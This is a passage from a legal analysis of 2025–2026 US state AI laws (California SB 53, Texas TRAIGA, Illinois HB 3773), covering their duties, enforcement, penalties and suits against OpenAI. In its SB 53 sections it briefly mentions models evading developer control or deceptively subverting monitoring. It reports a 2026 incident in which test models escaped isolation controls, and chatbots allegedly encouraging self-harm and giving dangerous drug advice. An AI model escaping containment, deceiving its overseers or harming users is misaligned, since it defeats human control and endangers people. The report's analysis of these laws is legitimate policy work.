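SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, the model must also do one of the following:

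- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The "single incident" requirement excludes many of the harms that worry other legislatures. If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations, this would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, so a model that repeats a textbook's account of a toxin does not create a catastrophic risk.

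### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and the safeguards it then applies;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy;
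- the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. The law sets no capability thresholds, and no state office has to approve the framework, so a developer could decide that only a very alarming test result calls for extra safeguards. Because the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague promises, such as a promise to consider appropriate safeguards, which are almost impossible to break.

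Publication reduces this problem but does not solve it. Researchers and competitors can compare frameworks, and a developer that weakens its own must publicly explain why. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported enough. For the companies that did, the main change is the duty to explain publicly why they dropped a commitment.

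An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement. This is probably its biggest weakness, because the state will mostly have to rely on developers or whistleblowers to report when a protocol isn't followed.

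### Reports to the public and the state

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report is short and covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

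Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A company needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

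A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents are:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
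- harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Of the categories of incidents that developers must report under SB 53, only the one on deception does not require actual harm. According to the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. If spies stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt. This seems like a mistake, because a report is most useful while the authorities can still prevent the harm.

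SB 53's deception item is narrow too. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* mentions a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models in cybersecurity tests got around isolation controls and accessed systems outside their intended environment. Unless someone was hurt, this was a critical safety incident only if the models deceived their developer. Escaping through a software flaw is not necessarily deceptive. The law also excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably would not apply to an ordinary test of hacking skill, though a developer could argue that it does.

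### Employees who raise the alarm

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This rule protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not leaks to a newspaper.

The rule covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of law, so the engineer may not be protected if the danger is real but legal. According to the Assembly analysis, amendments also removed contractors from the bill's protection.

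Large developers must set up an internal channel for making such reports anonymously. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that they need not share a report with anyone it accuses.

Employees can sue over retaliation, although only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties. An employee who was dismissed, for example, has to show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This high standard gives safety staff bargaining power inside the company.

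### What Texas drafted and then dropped

The October 2024 draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* focused on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that helps make consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The December 2024 version, HB 1709, kept most of the draft's duties but narrowed several.

| Duty | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 | TRAIGA as enacted |
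|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or contributes to one | AI that is the weightiest factor in a consequential decision | No high-risk category |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers | Same | None |
| Report from developer to deployer | Uses, limitations, metrics, risks and training data | Same, with some metrics from a federal framework | None |
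| Impact assessment by deployer | Twice a year and after substantial changes | Once a year and after substantial changes | None |
| Risk management policy | Developers and deployers | Same | None |
| Competent human oversight | Deployers | None | None |
| Report of discrimination to the state and affected consumers | Within 10 days, even if the harm was only likely | As soon as practicable, once the harm had happened | None |

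HB 1709's definition of a high-risk system would have been easy to avoid because it covered AI only if the company weighed the system's output "more heavily than any other factor". If a lender gave an AI score 40% of the weight in each decision, income 35% and repayment history 25%, the AI would be high-risk. If the lender changed the weights to 30%, 45% and 25%, the AI would no longer be high-risk, even though the score could still decide many applications. The October draft would have covered the AI in both cases.

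HB 1709 also partly contradicted itself on jobs. It listed employment among the consequential decisions but covered only decisions about a "consumer", and its definition of that word, the same as TRAIGA's, arguably excludes job applicants. The October draft avoided this problem by defining a consumer as any Texas resident.

Both drafts exempted small businesses. The legislature dropped this exemption along with the duties, so TRAIGA applies to more companies than the drafts would have but requires much less of them.

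HB 149's stated aims remained broader than its requirements. The sponsor's statement of intent, included in a May 2025 Senate Research Center analysis, cites testimony that unchecked AI may "inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". Impact assessments are designed to find accidental harms like these, but most of the bans the legislature enacted require intent.

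The attorney general's investigative powers retain parts of the impact assessment in earlier drafts of TRAIGA. Those drafts would have required deployers to document in advance nearly everything on the list of information the attorney general can now demand after a complaint. The main part of the assessment missing from that list is the analysis of whether the system might discriminate. A careful company may still want to prepare the listed information early, because doing so during an investigation is harder, but TRAIGA does not require it. Sidley Austin's *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026) also concludes that the act generally requires no impact assessments outside its sandbox program.

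Texas kept some preparation duties for its own government. A separate 2025 law, SB 1964, requires state agencies to give "heightened scrutiny" to AI that autonomously influences consequential decisions. GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports that in February 2026 the board of the Texas Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, adopted an AI code of ethics and minimum standards for such systems.

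### Reasonable care without a duty of care

TRAIGA's presumption of reasonable care, in section 552.105(c), is broader than in the two drafts, which granted it only to companies that had complied with their preparation duties. The Texas Legislature deleted both the duties and that condition, so every defendant now gets the presumption.

The attorney general could argue that the presumption implies a general duty of care, since the presumption would otherwise be pointless. TRAIGA's purposes, which include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", offer some support. But the argument is weak, because a statement of purpose does not normally create a duty and the legislature had removed an explicit duty.

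### The defenses and the NIST framework

Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant if "another person" uses its AI system in a way that TRAIGA prohibits. The developer of an ordinary image generator is therefore not liable if a customer uses it to make illegal pictures. Read literally, the defense might also protect a developer that designed its system to make illegal pictures, as long as only customers made them. A court should reject that reading because it would defeat the ban on developing such systems.

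The same section protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" through any of the following:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave;
- following guidelines set by applicable state agencies;
- an internal review process, *if* the defendant substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework for AI.

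TRAIGA names one such framework, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The voluntary 2024 profile describes 12 risks of generative AI, such as false information and help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. A company may instead use another nationally or internationally recognized framework, which would suit a maker of tools that only rank or score people.

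This TRAIGA provision, which summaries often call a NIST safe harbor, protects a company from liability only if it discovers its violation. The mention of NIST belongs to a clause that ends with "an internal review process", and the whole clause depends on the word "discovers". A company that follows every suggestion in the profile but never discovers its violation therefore has no defense under this provision. Following the framework is not always necessary either, since a company can qualify by discovering the violation through red-team testing.

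The framework matters mainly to a company that finds a problem in an internal review, for example when its compliance staff read old design documents. Even then, the company could try to call the review "testing", which does not require compliance with the framework. It is also hard to predict how a court would judge substantial compliance, because the framework is a list of suggestions, most of which will not suit any given company.

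The Senate Research Center's summary fits this narrower reading. It describes a defense for a defendant that discovers a violation "in certain manners" and does not mention NIST.

The feedback defense has a more serious problem. The attorney general must send a company written notice before suing it, and is arguably an "other person who believes a violation has occurred". On a literal reading, that notice would count as feedback and give every defendant a complete defense. Courts will have to avoid this result, most simply by requiring that the company discovered the violation before the notice arrived.

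Private companies probably gain little for now from the option of following state guidelines. The AI standards that the Department of Information Resources adopted in February cover government use, and the Texas AI Council cannot issue binding guidance.

Following NIST's guidance can still help a company in Texas indirectly. Most of TRAIGA's bans apply only if the company intended the harm, and records of a serious effort to find and reduce risks are good evidence that it did not.

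### The Texas sandbox and AI Council in 2026

TRAIGA's sandbox is the only part of the act that requires private companies to prepare for harm. An applicant must describe its AI system, explain how it will mitigate any adverse consequences of the test, and prove that it complies with federal AI law. It must also submit a "benefit assessment" that addresses potential impacts on consumers, privacy and public safety. Earlier drafts of the act called this document a "risk assessment".

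Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), an approved company can test its AI system in a regulatory sandbox for up to 36 months without the usual state licenses. The company must file quarterly reports on the system's performance, risk mitigation, and feedback from consumers and other affected people. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for violating a rule the program has waived. TRAIGA's bans and disclosure duties still apply, and the sandbox chapter does not expressly stop an injured person from suing under other law.

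The sandbox was more valuable under earlier drafts, which would also have exempted participants from duties on high-risk systems, since dropped, during development and testing. It might still greatly benefit a company whose AI does work that normally needs a state license. A company with an ordinary chatbot has little reason to apply.

Companies probably could not apply to TRAIGA's sandbox in the first half of 2026. Sidley Austin wrote in an article updated on May 21 that the Department of Information Resources had not yet publicized a standard application portal. By late August the department was working with six state agencies in an AI sandbox, but GovTech identifies this as the public-sector program under SB 1964. That program has its own statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2026), so its operation is not evidence that TRAIGA's sandbox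 had opened.

The Texas AI Council was not operating by then either. The head of the department told its board that appointments were still pending. The governor is to appoint three of the seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House two each. HB 1709 would have let the council adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI development, but under the enacted law it can only study, train and advise.

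The sandbox may have started slowly partly because the department must create it "in consultation with the council", which has no members yet. Money could be another reason. TRAIGA excuses state agencies from duties that the legislature has not specifically funded, and setting up a sandbox costs far more than posting a notice about a chatbot. A council appointed late in 2026 would also have little time to study the law and recommend changes before Texas's next regular legislative session begins in January 2027.

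### One frontier developer's checklist

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a model above SB 53's computing threshold and earns more than $500 million a year. It offers the model in California, Texas and Illinois, and its Chicago office uses AI to rank job applicants. The table lists the main duties under the three states' AI laws. It omits California's rules for employers and duties that apply only to particular products, such as companion chatbots.

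| Stage | California | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Publish the framework; tell safety staff their rights; open the anonymous channel | Check training goals and instructions for any purpose that TRAIGA bans | No duty as a developer |
| At release | Publish the transparency report and a summary of the training data | Nothing to file | Nothing to file |
| In operation | Follow the framework and review it yearly; send summaries on internal use, normally every three months | Test for violations and keep dated results (optional, but useful for a defense) | As an employer, give notice of AI in hiring; check the results for discrimination; avoid zip codes as proxies |
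| After something goes wrong | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger | No duty to report; correct any violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice | No duty to report |

A company can use much of the same testing in California and Texas. Red-team results can go into the California transparency report and, if they reveal a violation of TRAIGA, form the basis for a defense in Texas. The dates on those results could decide a Texas case, because a company has a much better claim to have discovered a violation if it found the problem before the attorney general wrote to it.

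## Who enforces the laws, with what penalties, and what was done in 2026

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under TRAIGA, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Illinois workers can start their own cases under HB 3773, and Californians can sue the operators of companion chatbots. Texas sued OpenAI in 2026, but under its older consumer protection law, not TRAIGA.

### From a complaint to a lawsuit in Texas

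A full TRAIGA case would go through these steps:

1. A consumer files a complaint on the attorney general's website.
2. The attorney general may send the company a civil investigative demand.
3. If the attorney general decides that the company broke the law, the office sends a written notice naming the provisions.
4. The company has 60 days to cure the violation and send proof.
5. If it does not, the attorney general can sue for penalties, an injunction and the costs of the case.

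TRAIGA did not require the complaint page until September 1, 2026, but Texans could probably complain earlier. In June 2026, the Texas Attorney General's page *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directed people with complaints about AI systems to the office's privacy form. That page did not mention TRAIGA, so it is unclear whether the form is the "online mechanism" that the act requires.

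Section 552.103 lets the attorney general demand information after receiving a complaint "through the online mechanism", so a company could challenge a demand that followed a phone call, a news report or a letter. In the first months of 2026, before that mechanism existed, the attorney general arguably could not issue any TRAIGA demands.

The attorney general can get around this in two ways. The office needs only its own determination, not a complaint, to send the notice of violation in step 3, so it could skip the demand if public evidence were strong enough. The office can also investigate under other laws. In August 2025, before TRAIGA took effect, it sent civil investigative demands to two AI developers whose chatbots allegedly posed as licensed mental health professionals. Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers* reports that those demands concerned possible violations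 of consumer protection law.

Texas has a second complaint rule in SB 1964, its law on government AI. A section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2025) has required the attorney general since September 2025 to set up a web page for complaints about AI systems. Any "person" can use it, including someone who believes that an AI system unlawfully harmed their "financial livelihood". That describes a rejected job applicant, who is arguably not a consumer under TRAIGA. The attorney general's office must forward these complaints to the Department of Information Resources, and the person can ask the department for an explanation. If the office uses one form for both laws, an applicant's complaint might also support a TRAIGA demand, though a company could object that only consumers can use TRAIGA's mechanism.

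The attorney general's page warns people who complain that the office may never contact them again and that complaints are open to the public under Texas law. The possibility of public disclosure could deter a victim of a sexual deepfake from complaining. Even so, the office received more than 2,000 privacy complaints in about a year after opening a privacy portal in July 2024, according to an email from the Texas Attorney General.

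### Waiting 60 days in an emergency

On January 12, 2026, less than two weeks after TRAIGA took effect, more than 40 Democrats in the Texas House asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate the sexualized images that users of the social network X were making with its chatbot, Grok. Hoodline's *Texas Democrats Urge Paxton To Investigate Grok AI* (2026) quotes Representative Mihaela Plesa, who led the group, as saying that Paxton "has the authority to ask X to shut down" during an investigation.

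Paxton could have asked a company to stop, but TRAIGA gave him no power to require it. Only a court can order a company to stop, and the attorney general may not bring "an action" of any kind until the 60th day after the notice. The act has no exception for emergencies, so if a chatbot were deliberately encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, the attorney general would have to wait two months or use another law.

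Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, the attorney general normally has to give a company only seven days' notice before suing. No notice is required if the attorney general believes an immediate restraining order is needed. A DTPA case can continue after the company stops the conduct, unlike a TRAIGA case, which ends if the company cures the violation in time.

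### Violations that nobody can cure

TRAIGA sets different penalties for "curable" and "uncurable" violations but defines neither word. Suppose a company instructed its companion chatbot to validate suicidal plans, and a user later killed himself. The violation is uncurable if it includes the death. If it consists only of deploying the chatbot with that instruction, the company can cure it by deleting the instruction, and the attorney general then cannot sue.

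The first reading fits the wording better, because section 552.052 forbids developing or deploying a system in certain ways whether or not anyone is hurt. But that reading would make almost every violation curable, and the legislature clearly expected some not to be. A court might therefore consider whether the company can still undo the effects. A developer that released a model designed to make child sexual abuse images could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, so it could not cure that violation under either reading.

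A company that receives a notice has a strong reason to say it has cured the violation, even when that is doubtful. If the attorney general disagrees and sues, a judge decides whether the company cured it. The matter may never become public if the attorney general accepts the company's claim, because TRAIGA does not require the office to publish its notices. The number of TRAIGA lawsuits will therefore understate how often Texas uses the act.

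### What a Texas violation costs

The Texas Legislature set a minimum as well as a maximum for each penalty:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, or for breaking the written statement that a company gives the attorney general when it claims a cure;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable violation;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

Suppose a clinic uses AI to help diagnose patients without telling them. It receives a notice, does nothing for 60 days, and then continues for another 30 before adding a disclosure to its intake form. The table gives the penalty range for a single violation if the court counts only those last 30 days and adds the daily penalty to the base penalty. It also includes uncurable violations for comparison.

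| Violation | Base penalty | Daily penalty for 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curable, continuing for 30 days | $10,000 to $12,000 | $60,000 to $1,200,000 | $70,000 to $1,212,000 |
| Uncurable, already over | $80,000 to $200,000 | None | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Uncurable, continuing for 30 days | $80,000 to $200,000 | $60,000 to $1,200,000 | $140,000 to $1,400,000 |

The act does not specify when the daily penalty starts. If the daily penalty also applied during the 60-day cure period, the clinic would owe between $190,000 and $3,612,000. It is also uncertain whether a court would add the base and daily penalties together. If the daily penalty replaced the base penalty, the clinic would owe between $60,000 and $1,200,000 for 30 days.

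At the maximum rates, the penalty for a curable violation exceeds the penalty for a completed uncurable one after five days. A clinic that ignores a violation notice could therefore owe more than a company that deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide and has since shut it down.

A more important uncertainty is how courts will count violations. TRAIGA mostly forbids developing or deploying a system, so one harmful chatbot may be one violation even if a million Texans used it. The maximum penalty would then be trivial for a large company. The attorney general could argue that the company commits a new violation each time it provides the system to someone, but the text gives little guidance on this. The clinic is in a worse position because the act requires notice to each patient, so failing to notify 50 patients could count as 50 violations.

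TRAIGA also allows a state licensing agency to suspend or revoke a license, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, for violating one of the act's bans or disclosure duties. The agency can do this only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action.

The older Texas law on biometric identifiers has its own penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Section 552.054(c) of TRAIGA makes a violation of that law a TRAIGA violation too. The attorney general would rarely want to use this provision, because the older law is faster and has no cure period, so a company can't escape by correcting its conduct. The older law also led to Meta's $1.4 billion settlement, which Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* calls the largest of its kind for a single state.

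### How a worker brings a case in Illinois

A worker who believes an employer violated HB 3773 starts by filing a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, generally within two years. The department investigates at no cost to the worker. If it finds substantial evidence of a violation, the worker can take the case to the Illinois Human Rights Commission or sue in a state circuit court. If the department dismisses the charge, the worker can ask the commission to review the dismissal or sue. The department normally has 365 days to investigate, but a worker can opt out early and go to court.

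The commission or court can order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote the person it discriminated against, and to pay that person's lost wages, other actual damages and attorney's fees. The act does not cap actual damages, whereas federal law caps damages for harms such as emotional distress at $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the employer's size. The Illinois attorney general can separately sue over a pattern or practice of discrimination and seek civil penalties.

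Suppose a biased résumé tool led an employer to reject an applicant for a job that paid $5,000 a month. She was out of permanent work for ten months and earned $20,000 from temporary jobs. Her lost wages are 10 × $5,000 − $20,000 = $30,000, and she could also claim for emotional distress. A successful TRAIGA case against the same employer might cost it more, but all the money would go to the state of Texas.

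She would still have to show that she was rejected because of the tool and not because of a stronger competitor. This is difficult when 200 people applied for three positions. An employer's failure to give notice that it uses AI is easier to prove but usually causes no measurable loss, so a worker with only that claim might win little more than legal fees and an order requiring the employer to give the notice.

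### California, New Hampshire and the privacy acts

| Law | Who can bring a case | Penalty or remedy | Cure period |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA | Attorney general | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus daily penalties | 60 days |
| HB 3773 | Worker; state officials | Job, lost wages, other damages, legal fees | None |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Attorney general | At least $1,000 per violation, for the child or parent | 90 days |
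| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more; injunction; legal fees | None |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| California SB 942 | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel | $5,000 per violation per day | None |
| California's privacy act | Privacy agency, attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional or involving children | At the agency's discretion |
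| Indiana and Kentucky privacy acts | Attorney general | Up to $7,500 per violation | 30 days |
| Rhode Island privacy act | Attorney general | Up to $10,000 per violation | None |

Total liability under SB 243, at $1,000 per violation, could easily exceed a $1 million penalty under SB 53. If 2,000 teenagers each proved one violation and a resulting injury, the chatbot's operator would owe at least $2 million plus their lawyers' fees. A frontier developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would owe at most $1 million for that violation. SB 53's full duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent.

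To sue under SB 243, a person must prove an injury, so a user who merely noticed that the operator had not published its suicide protocol could not sue. A family whose child talked to a chatbot about suicide and never saw a crisis line has a much better case. The law gives the operator no time to correct the problem before a lawsuit.

It seems likely that only New Hampshire's attorney general can sue under HB 143. If so, a family depends on the attorney general to collect what the company owes it. Enforcement is then least likely for a single family with a small claim, even though a fixed minimum payment normally helps in such cases.

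AB 2013, California's training data law, doesn't set its own penalty. Officials would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted a developer's failure to post a training data summary as one violation, the penalty could be less than a lawyer would charge to write the summary.

The privacy acts' cure periods weaken the right to opt out of profiling. A landlord in Indiana could ignore an applicant's opt-out until the attorney general sent a letter, then comply within 30 days and pay no penalty. Rhode Island's act has no cure period, so the attorney general there could seek a penalty immediately.

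### Texas's lawsuit against OpenAI

Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County, near Dallas, on October 23, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, neither of which relies on TRAIGA. One is under the DTPA, and the other is under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a Texas law on children's data and parental controls.

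Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers and advertised an unreliable product as reliable. The state also claims that ChatGPT promotes self-harm and simulates human emotions to win users' trust. The petition that opened the lawsuit describes a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. His parents have sued separately.

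In the SCOPE Act count, Texas alleges that OpenAI has no age verification in the free version of ChatGPT, asks users of the paid version for an age without checking it, and does not give parents the controls the law requires.

This second count may fail. Most of the SCOPE Act covers services on which users can interact with one another, create profiles and post content for others to see. A private conversation with ChatGPT does not obviously fit that description. *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*, published by Hetzscholdt (2026), makes this objection. OpenAI's own chatbot wrote the analysis, so it warrants caution, but the objection follows from the words of the act. Texas could respond that some ChatGPT features let users share content, but it would then have to show that those features satisfy every part of the test.

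Texas wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, the surrender of any money OpenAI gained unlawfully, and attorneys' fees. It also wants an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, and another barring it from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved outside evaluator has reviewed its safeguards and approved the release.

The second request goes further than any of the 2026 state laws because it asks a judge to impose something close to licensing on one company. Even California's SB 53 doesn't make developers wait for approval. The Texas attorney general made the request a year after the state's legislature removed even routine impact assessments from TRAIGA. A court would probably hesitate to grant it, because an injunction normally has to match the violation the state has proved. If Texas wins, a narrower order, such as a ban on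 particular safety claims, seems much more likely.

### Why consumer protection law was the better tool

Texas would have struggled to bring the same case under TRAIGA, partly because it would have had to prove that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide or crime, and the petition mostly alleges deception.

Timing was another obstacle. If Paxton had sent a TRAIGA notice on October 23, he could not have sued until December 22, about two weeks before a new attorney general was due to take over. OpenAI could also have used those 60 days to change ChatGPT and claim it had cured the alleged violation.

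Texas could also seek larger penalties under the DTPA. TRAIGA's highest penalty for a completed violation is $200,000, the same as for 20 DTPA violations at $10,000 each. If Texas persuaded the court to count one violation for each of 10,000 misled Texans, the maximum DTPA penalty would be $100 million. OpenAI would argue that each false statement should count once, however many people saw it.

Texas also reads the DTPA very broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that Texas believes it can pursue a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed. This reading is plausible because the DTPA's reliance requirement appears in the section on consumers' own lawsuits. Bracewell and Syed warn that this reading lets the state compare any public statement by a technology company, even an old or subjective one, with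 what the company does.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer breaks a promise in its framework, California can seek a penalty, and Texas could also treat the broken promise as a deceptive statement to Texans under the DTPA. The DTPA may therefore matter more to a frontier developer in Texas than the state's AI act does.

### Other actions in 2026

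Before suing OpenAI, Texas sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in the same county under the same two laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. In the year before the OpenAI suit, Paxton also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok and Roblox under consumer protection laws, Klibanoff reports. Even earlier, he opened an investigation of the chatbot company Character.AI and 14 other companies under the SCOPE Act and the state's consumer privacy law, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI*.

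Texas hired private lawyers for the OpenAI case, including Ashley Keller, whose firm, Keller Postman, also represents Florida in its suit against the company. The firm worked on Texas's biometric case against Meta as well, according to its *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Hiring such a firm lets a state sue a company even if its own staff might not have time to handle the case. It also encourages states to bring similar claims, because the firm can reuse its evidence and arguments.

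Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, nine days before Texas did. Most of these states have no law like TRAIGA, which suggests that a state doesn't need an AI act to sue over a harmful chatbot.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot preyed on children and led them into self-harm, according to *Florida takes OpenAI to court, claims ChatGPT endangers users*. Any claim under Kentucky's new privacy act would have faced an early objection, because the act took effect on January 1 and requires 30 days' written notice before a suit. The state could hardly have completed that notice period within the month.

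Illinois cases under HB 3773 will take longer to become visible because the department can investigate a charge for 365 days. A charge filed in January 2026 might not reach the commission or a court until 2027. The lack of final rules on notice may slow these cases further, since investigators have no detailed standard to apply.

### A new attorney general in Texas

Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the election for Texas attorney general on November 3, 2026, and takes office in January 2027. He defeated the Republican Mayes Middleton and will be the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years, according to Klibanoff's *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset* (2026). Paxton did not run again because he was the Republican nominee for the US Senate.

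Klibanoff's *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (2026) reports that Johnson plans to review cases he considers politicized and to stop defending some laws passed by Republicans. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* adds that he and the new governor both promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection. None of these commitments is specifically about AI.

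The promise of stronger consumer protection suggests that Johnson will continue the OpenAI case. But Paxton filed it 11 days before an election in his Senate campaign, which Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, was helping to fund. Johnson could decide the case was partly political and still continue it, perhaps without the request to approve every new model.

He could also start using TRAIGA. If he sent a notice in the first week of January, he could sue by early March. Grok would be an obvious subject for an investigation, but the act's "sole intent" requirement would make a claim about its images very difficult to win. The DTPA would probably be the better choice for him too, for the same reasons it was for Paxton.

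### One enforcer or many

Letting only Texas's attorney general enforce TRAIGA has some advantages. The office can demand documents before it sues, while a private plaintiff usually has to describe the violation in a complaint first. This matters for bans that depend on what a company intended, because the best evidence of intent is inside the company. Many users have also agreed to arbitration clauses, which send their disputes to a private arbitrator but do not bind the state.

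Exclusive enforcement also protects companies from weak cases. TRAIGA leaves "intentionally aims" and "curable" undefined and sets a minimum penalty of $10,000. If anyone could sue for that amount, some lawyers would file doubtful claims hoping for a quick settlement. Illinois had a similar problem with its biometric law, and the legislature reduced the damages in 2024.

Ferraro and Saber's *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (2025) argues that the act limits what Texas can punish but expands what it can investigate. This is true of systems that deceive no consumer, such as an employer's hiring software. The expansion is smaller for consumer chatbots, because the attorney general could already demand documents under the DTPA without first receiving an online complaint.

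The disadvantage is that one official decides whether to enforce the law. By late October, Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok. That does not prove favoritism, since Paxton had sued several other large companies and TRAIGA was a poor fit for the images. But he could have investigated Grok under consumer protection law, as he had other chatbots. Three teenagers from Tennessee, who did not need an attorney general's permission to sue, filed a federal class action accusing Musk's company xAI of creating and spreading sexualized images of them.

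Texans with a similar complaint can still sue under other laws, such as negligence law or the DTPA's own provision for consumers, but they can't rely on TRAIGA. Section 552.101(b) denies a private right of action for violating the act "or any other law". The phrase is awkward, but the most sensible reading is that a TRAIGA violation can't be the basis for a claim under another statute or under negligence law. The act also overrides city and county rules on the use of AI, so local governments can't make up for this with their own ordinances.

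Exclusive state enforcement makes most sense for rules like SB 53's, because a late safety report injures nobody in particular. It makes less sense for suicide, sexual deepfakes and discrimination, which have identifiable victims who need compensation. Illinois has the better model for those harms. Its agency investigates workers' claims for free and screens out some weak ones, but it cannot stop a worker from going to court. Texas could similarly let injured people sue for their actual losses if the attorney general declines to act within a few months. Without fixed minimum damages, such suits would be much less attractive to lawyers looking for quick settlements.

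## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried since December 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws it considers too burdensome. By early December 2026 it had not overridden TRAIGA, HB 3773 or SB 53. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law preempts, or displaces, a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and agencies sometimes can through regulations Congress has authorized, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone.

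### The executive order of December 11, 2025

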